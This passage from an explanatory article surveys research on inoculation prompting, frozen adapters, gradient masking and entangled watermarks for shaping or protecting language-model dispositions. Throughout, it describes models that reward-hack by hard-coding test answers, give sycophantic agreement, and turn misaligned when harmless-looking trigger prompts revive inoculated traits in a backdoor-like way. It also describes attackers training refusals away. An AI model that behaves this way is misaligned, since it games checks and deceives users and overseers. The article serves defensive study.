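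Masking also made the model worse at biology before the block was deleted, with a penalty of 85%. Wybitul and colleagues used a block of the same size, which strengthens the suspicion that their most separated models forgot biology more easily partly because they had learned it less well. A looser form of masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but it removed less biology, with a penalty of 88% after deletion. In these small models, at least, learning a subject well conflicted with keeping it separable.

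### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Gradient masking requires control over how training updates the weights. With inoculation prompting, developers change only the prompts, requesting the unwanted trait during training and dropping the request afterwards. Two teams published the method in October 2025, after discovering that they were testing the same idea.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. With unmodified training prompts, the model picked up both habits. When every training prompt began "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

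Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let q be the probability of an answer under the behaviour that training rewards, π₀ its probability from the original model with a neutral prompt, and πₛ its probability with the inoculation prompt. Up to a constant factor, the remaining push towards that answer is

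log(q/π₀) − log(πₛ/π₀) = log(q/πₛ)

Suppose training always rewards Spanish, so q = 1, and the original model uses Spanish 1% of the time normally and 98% of the time when told to. Adding the instruction during training reduces the push towards Spanish from about 4.6 to 0.02. The instruction doesn't cover capitals, so the model still has to learn to use them.

The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data that contained insecure code, reward hacking or merely odd tastes in art and music. Broad misbehaviour fell sharply in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow habits.

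In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculated models still acquire useful skills. They trained a Qwen model on programs that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to one visible test. Their inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass that test, even if it failed on other inputs. With two of the four prompt wordings, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Presumably, the cheating examples taught it to follow instructions and write valid code without making cheating its default.

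How well inoculation prompts worked depended on their wording. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better during it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. No correlation could be calculated in the fifth because none of the prompts changed the model's behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues also saw early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user after training on a rebuilt version of the wrong-answer test.

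### The trait can return with the right prompt

Inoculation often leaves the trait in the model, tied to the training prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues inoculated a Qwen model against five kinds of bad advice (*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, 2026). On average, its answers were misaligned 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt from training.

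A request for malice might produce some of that by itself, so harmless prompts are better evidence. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculated GPT-4.1 model gave misaligned answers when the prompt merely described it as truth-seeking. The original model and one trained on secure code did not. They also trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters then led some of them to say they were Hitler.

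These triggers may resemble each other inside the model, even though they look arbitrary to a reader. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar a model's activity just before it answered was to its average activity on the inoculated training examples. For misalignment, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly a prompt revived the trait in a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one. The correlations for similarity between the texts of the prompts were lower, at 0.67 and 0.51. Testers could use such a measure to choose which prompts to try, although the experiment doesn't show that the similarity causes the trait to return.

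Wanted traits can become tied to the training prompt too. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, taught a model to be playful and to answer in French, and inoculated it against playfulness. Both traits were weaker without the prompt. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. In most of their other experiments, though, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. Sometimes a prompt unrelated to either trait also weakened what the model had learned. Some of the apparent success of inoculation therefore comes from testing the model with a different prompt than it was trained with.

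Training a model on its own answers helps in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when it had written them itself. Training on its own answers also stopped related but harmless prompts from triggering any misalignment. The same method did not reliably help Qwen3-32B.

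An inoculated trait is therefore more like a backdoor than like deleted knowledge. It might also be as durable as a backdoor, since later safety training is unlikely to include the prompts that trigger it.

### Holding one part still while training another

If the prompt never requests the unwanted trait, that request can't become a trigger for it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to produce the unwanted trait, then froze it and attached it to the model. They next trained a second adapter on data showing both the wanted and unwanted traits, then discarded the first. Because the frozen adapter already supplied the unwanted trait, training put less pressure on the second adapter to learn it.

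In three experiments where inoculation prompting left surprising triggers, the basic version of this method left none that the researchers could find. It also worked for traits that no prompt could bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't yet know. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers had little effect, so the method evidently works because of the trait its adapter carries.

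The basic version also weakened the wanted traits more than inoculation prompting did. Two variants, which let the model adjust how strongly the frozen adapter acted, kept more of the wanted traits but let some triggers return. The adapters did better on average across nine experiments, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

An experiment published in July 2026 reversed this arrangement by training the model's own weights beneath a frozen adapter. The researcher wanted to link two unrelated traits. The adapter made a small Qwen model write in capitals. The researcher trained the model to love owls while the adapter was attached and to answer normally while it was detached, alternating between the two in small batches.

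Without the adapter, the finished model behaved normally. But it favoured owls when a newly trained adapter made it write in capitals, or when the researcher started its answer in capitals, showed it examples in capitals, or steered its internal activity toward capitals. Asking for capitals in the system prompt had little effect. The preference for owls was evidently linked to an internal state that several methods could produce, rather than to capital letters as such.

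The researcher then linked owls to the misalignment that follows training on bad financial advice. After new training on such advice, a 7-billion-parameter model named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. After training on two other kinds of bad advice, which had not been used to create the link, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time. This supports the idea that different kinds of bad advice lead to a shared misaligned persona.

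The same approach can weaken a link that already exists. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the model beneath it to answer unrelated questions as the original model would. The table shows how often models misbehaved when newly trained on bad advice, before and after the five rounds.

| Bad advice used in the new training | Misbehaviour on the same subject | Broad misbehaviour |
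|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Finance | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Extreme sports | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

The model still learned to give bad financial and sporting advice, but that advice led to at most about half as much broad misbehaviour. Like the pruning by Orgad and colleagues, this result suggests that developers can weaken the link between a narrow habit and a broad disposition before harmful training.

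This kind of link means that one trait makes another more likely, which is not quite the same as making it hard to remove. The experiment didn't test whether the love of owls had become harder to remove, or whether removing it would damage any useful skill.

### A watermark that survives copying

An older line of work tried to raise entanglement so that removing a behaviour would damage the model. A customer who buys access to a company's image classifier may copy it by collecting its answers and training a new model on them. To prove theft, the company can add a watermark by training the classifier to mislabel a secret set of odd inputs, such as pictures with a white square in one corner. Another model that makes the same mistakes is probably a stolen copy. But if the thief sends the classifier only ordinary pictures, the copy usually lacks the watermark.

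Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show why with a tiny network. Its task is to answer "yes" when two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 1. Its watermark is to answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1. It answers "yes" when the following sum is positive:

x₁ + 2 max(0, x₂) − max(0, x₂ + 2) + 1

For ordinary inputs this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct for the task. When x₂ = −1, it equals x₁, so the watermark works too. A thief who sees only ordinary inputs learns something close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is negative when x₂ = −1, so the watermark is lost. The task and the watermark shared the unit that computes max(0, x₂ + 2), but this didn't protect the watermark because the thief could do the task equally well with different weights.

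Their remedy was to make the classifier represent watermarked and ordinary pictures alike. They measured this with the soft nearest neighbour loss:

−average of log [ Σ(same group) exp(−d²/T) / Σ(all) exp(−d²/T) ]

Here d is the distance between two points, and T sets how much nearby points count. If a point has one neighbour from its own group and one equally close from the other group, the ratio is ½ and the score is 0.69. If the other group is very far away, the score is close to 0. Training alternated between the ordinary task and batches that raised this score for watermarked pictures and ordinary pictures with the same label.

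The watermark lowered the original classifier's accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average. Stolen copies gave the secret label to more than 38% of watermarked inputs on average, compared with under 10% for the best earlier method. This let the owner claim ownership of a copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. Standard defences against backdoors failed to remove the watermark.

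A 38% survival rate is enough for a watermark, because an unrelated classifier would rarely make the same mistakes, but a model that refused only 38% of dangerous requests would offer hardly any protection. Jia and colleagues also assumed that the thief didn't know the trigger, but anyone who wants to remove refusal knows which behaviour to train against.

### Binding good behaviour to useful skills

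The equivalent for a language model would be to make refusal so entangled with, say, programming that removing refusal would also ruin the code the model writes. The closest evidence comes from Sam and colleagues, who found that adding safety data during pretraining can make refusal last longer, though they didn't measure how entangled refusal was with other skills.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a less encouraging result. It compared two models whose pretraining was meant to instil good behaviour with one that had ordinary pretraining, all with 6.9 billion parameters. After harmful fine-tuning without inoculation, all three showed emergent misalignment at nearly the same rate, between 6.6% and 7.3%. A strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate to between 0.2% and 0.3% in every model. In this test, changing how the models were fine-tuned mattered much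 more than trying to instil good behaviour during pretraining.

There are also reasons to expect binding to be difficult. A developer would have to block every weight change that removes the disposition with little loss of capability, since even one was enough in the two-parameter example. Fine-tuning might still create new ways to remove it, as it seemed to when Wei and colleagues froze the weights that refusal needs. An attacker could also remove the refusals and then retrain the lost skill. If removing refusal cut a model's programming score from 80 to 40, but a day of retraining brought it back to 78, binding would have set the attacker back by two points and a day. The backdoored Qwen model regained much of its mathematical ability in a similar way.

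If binding did work, developers would face the same obstacle as attackers whenever they wanted to change the behaviour. The obstacle would be much less serious for small changes, because in the formula for the smallest loss, the loss grows with the square of the reduction. If removing a disposition entirely meant losing 20 points, weakening it by a tenth everywhere would mean losing about 0.2, so binding could deter removal while still allowing small adjustments.

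Developers rarely want to weaken a disposition equally in every situation. They might, for example, want a model to stop refusing questions about vaccines but keep refusing questions about weapons. This leaves fewer easy ways to change the model, and could be much harder than weakening refusal everywhere. Entangling a disposition with a skill also means that later training that alters the skill can accidentally change the disposition.

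The worst case is a disposition that turns out to be wrong altogether, such as a habit of deferring to a source that later proves unreliable. Binding therefore makes most sense for behaviour that developers are very unlikely to regret, such as refusing to help build biological weapons. For more doubtful behaviour, they could keep a copy of the model from before the binding and retrain from it. An attacker who has only the released model can't do this, so binding might hinder attackers more than developers. But if binding works only when it begins in pretraining, developers would have to repeat most of the training to undo it.
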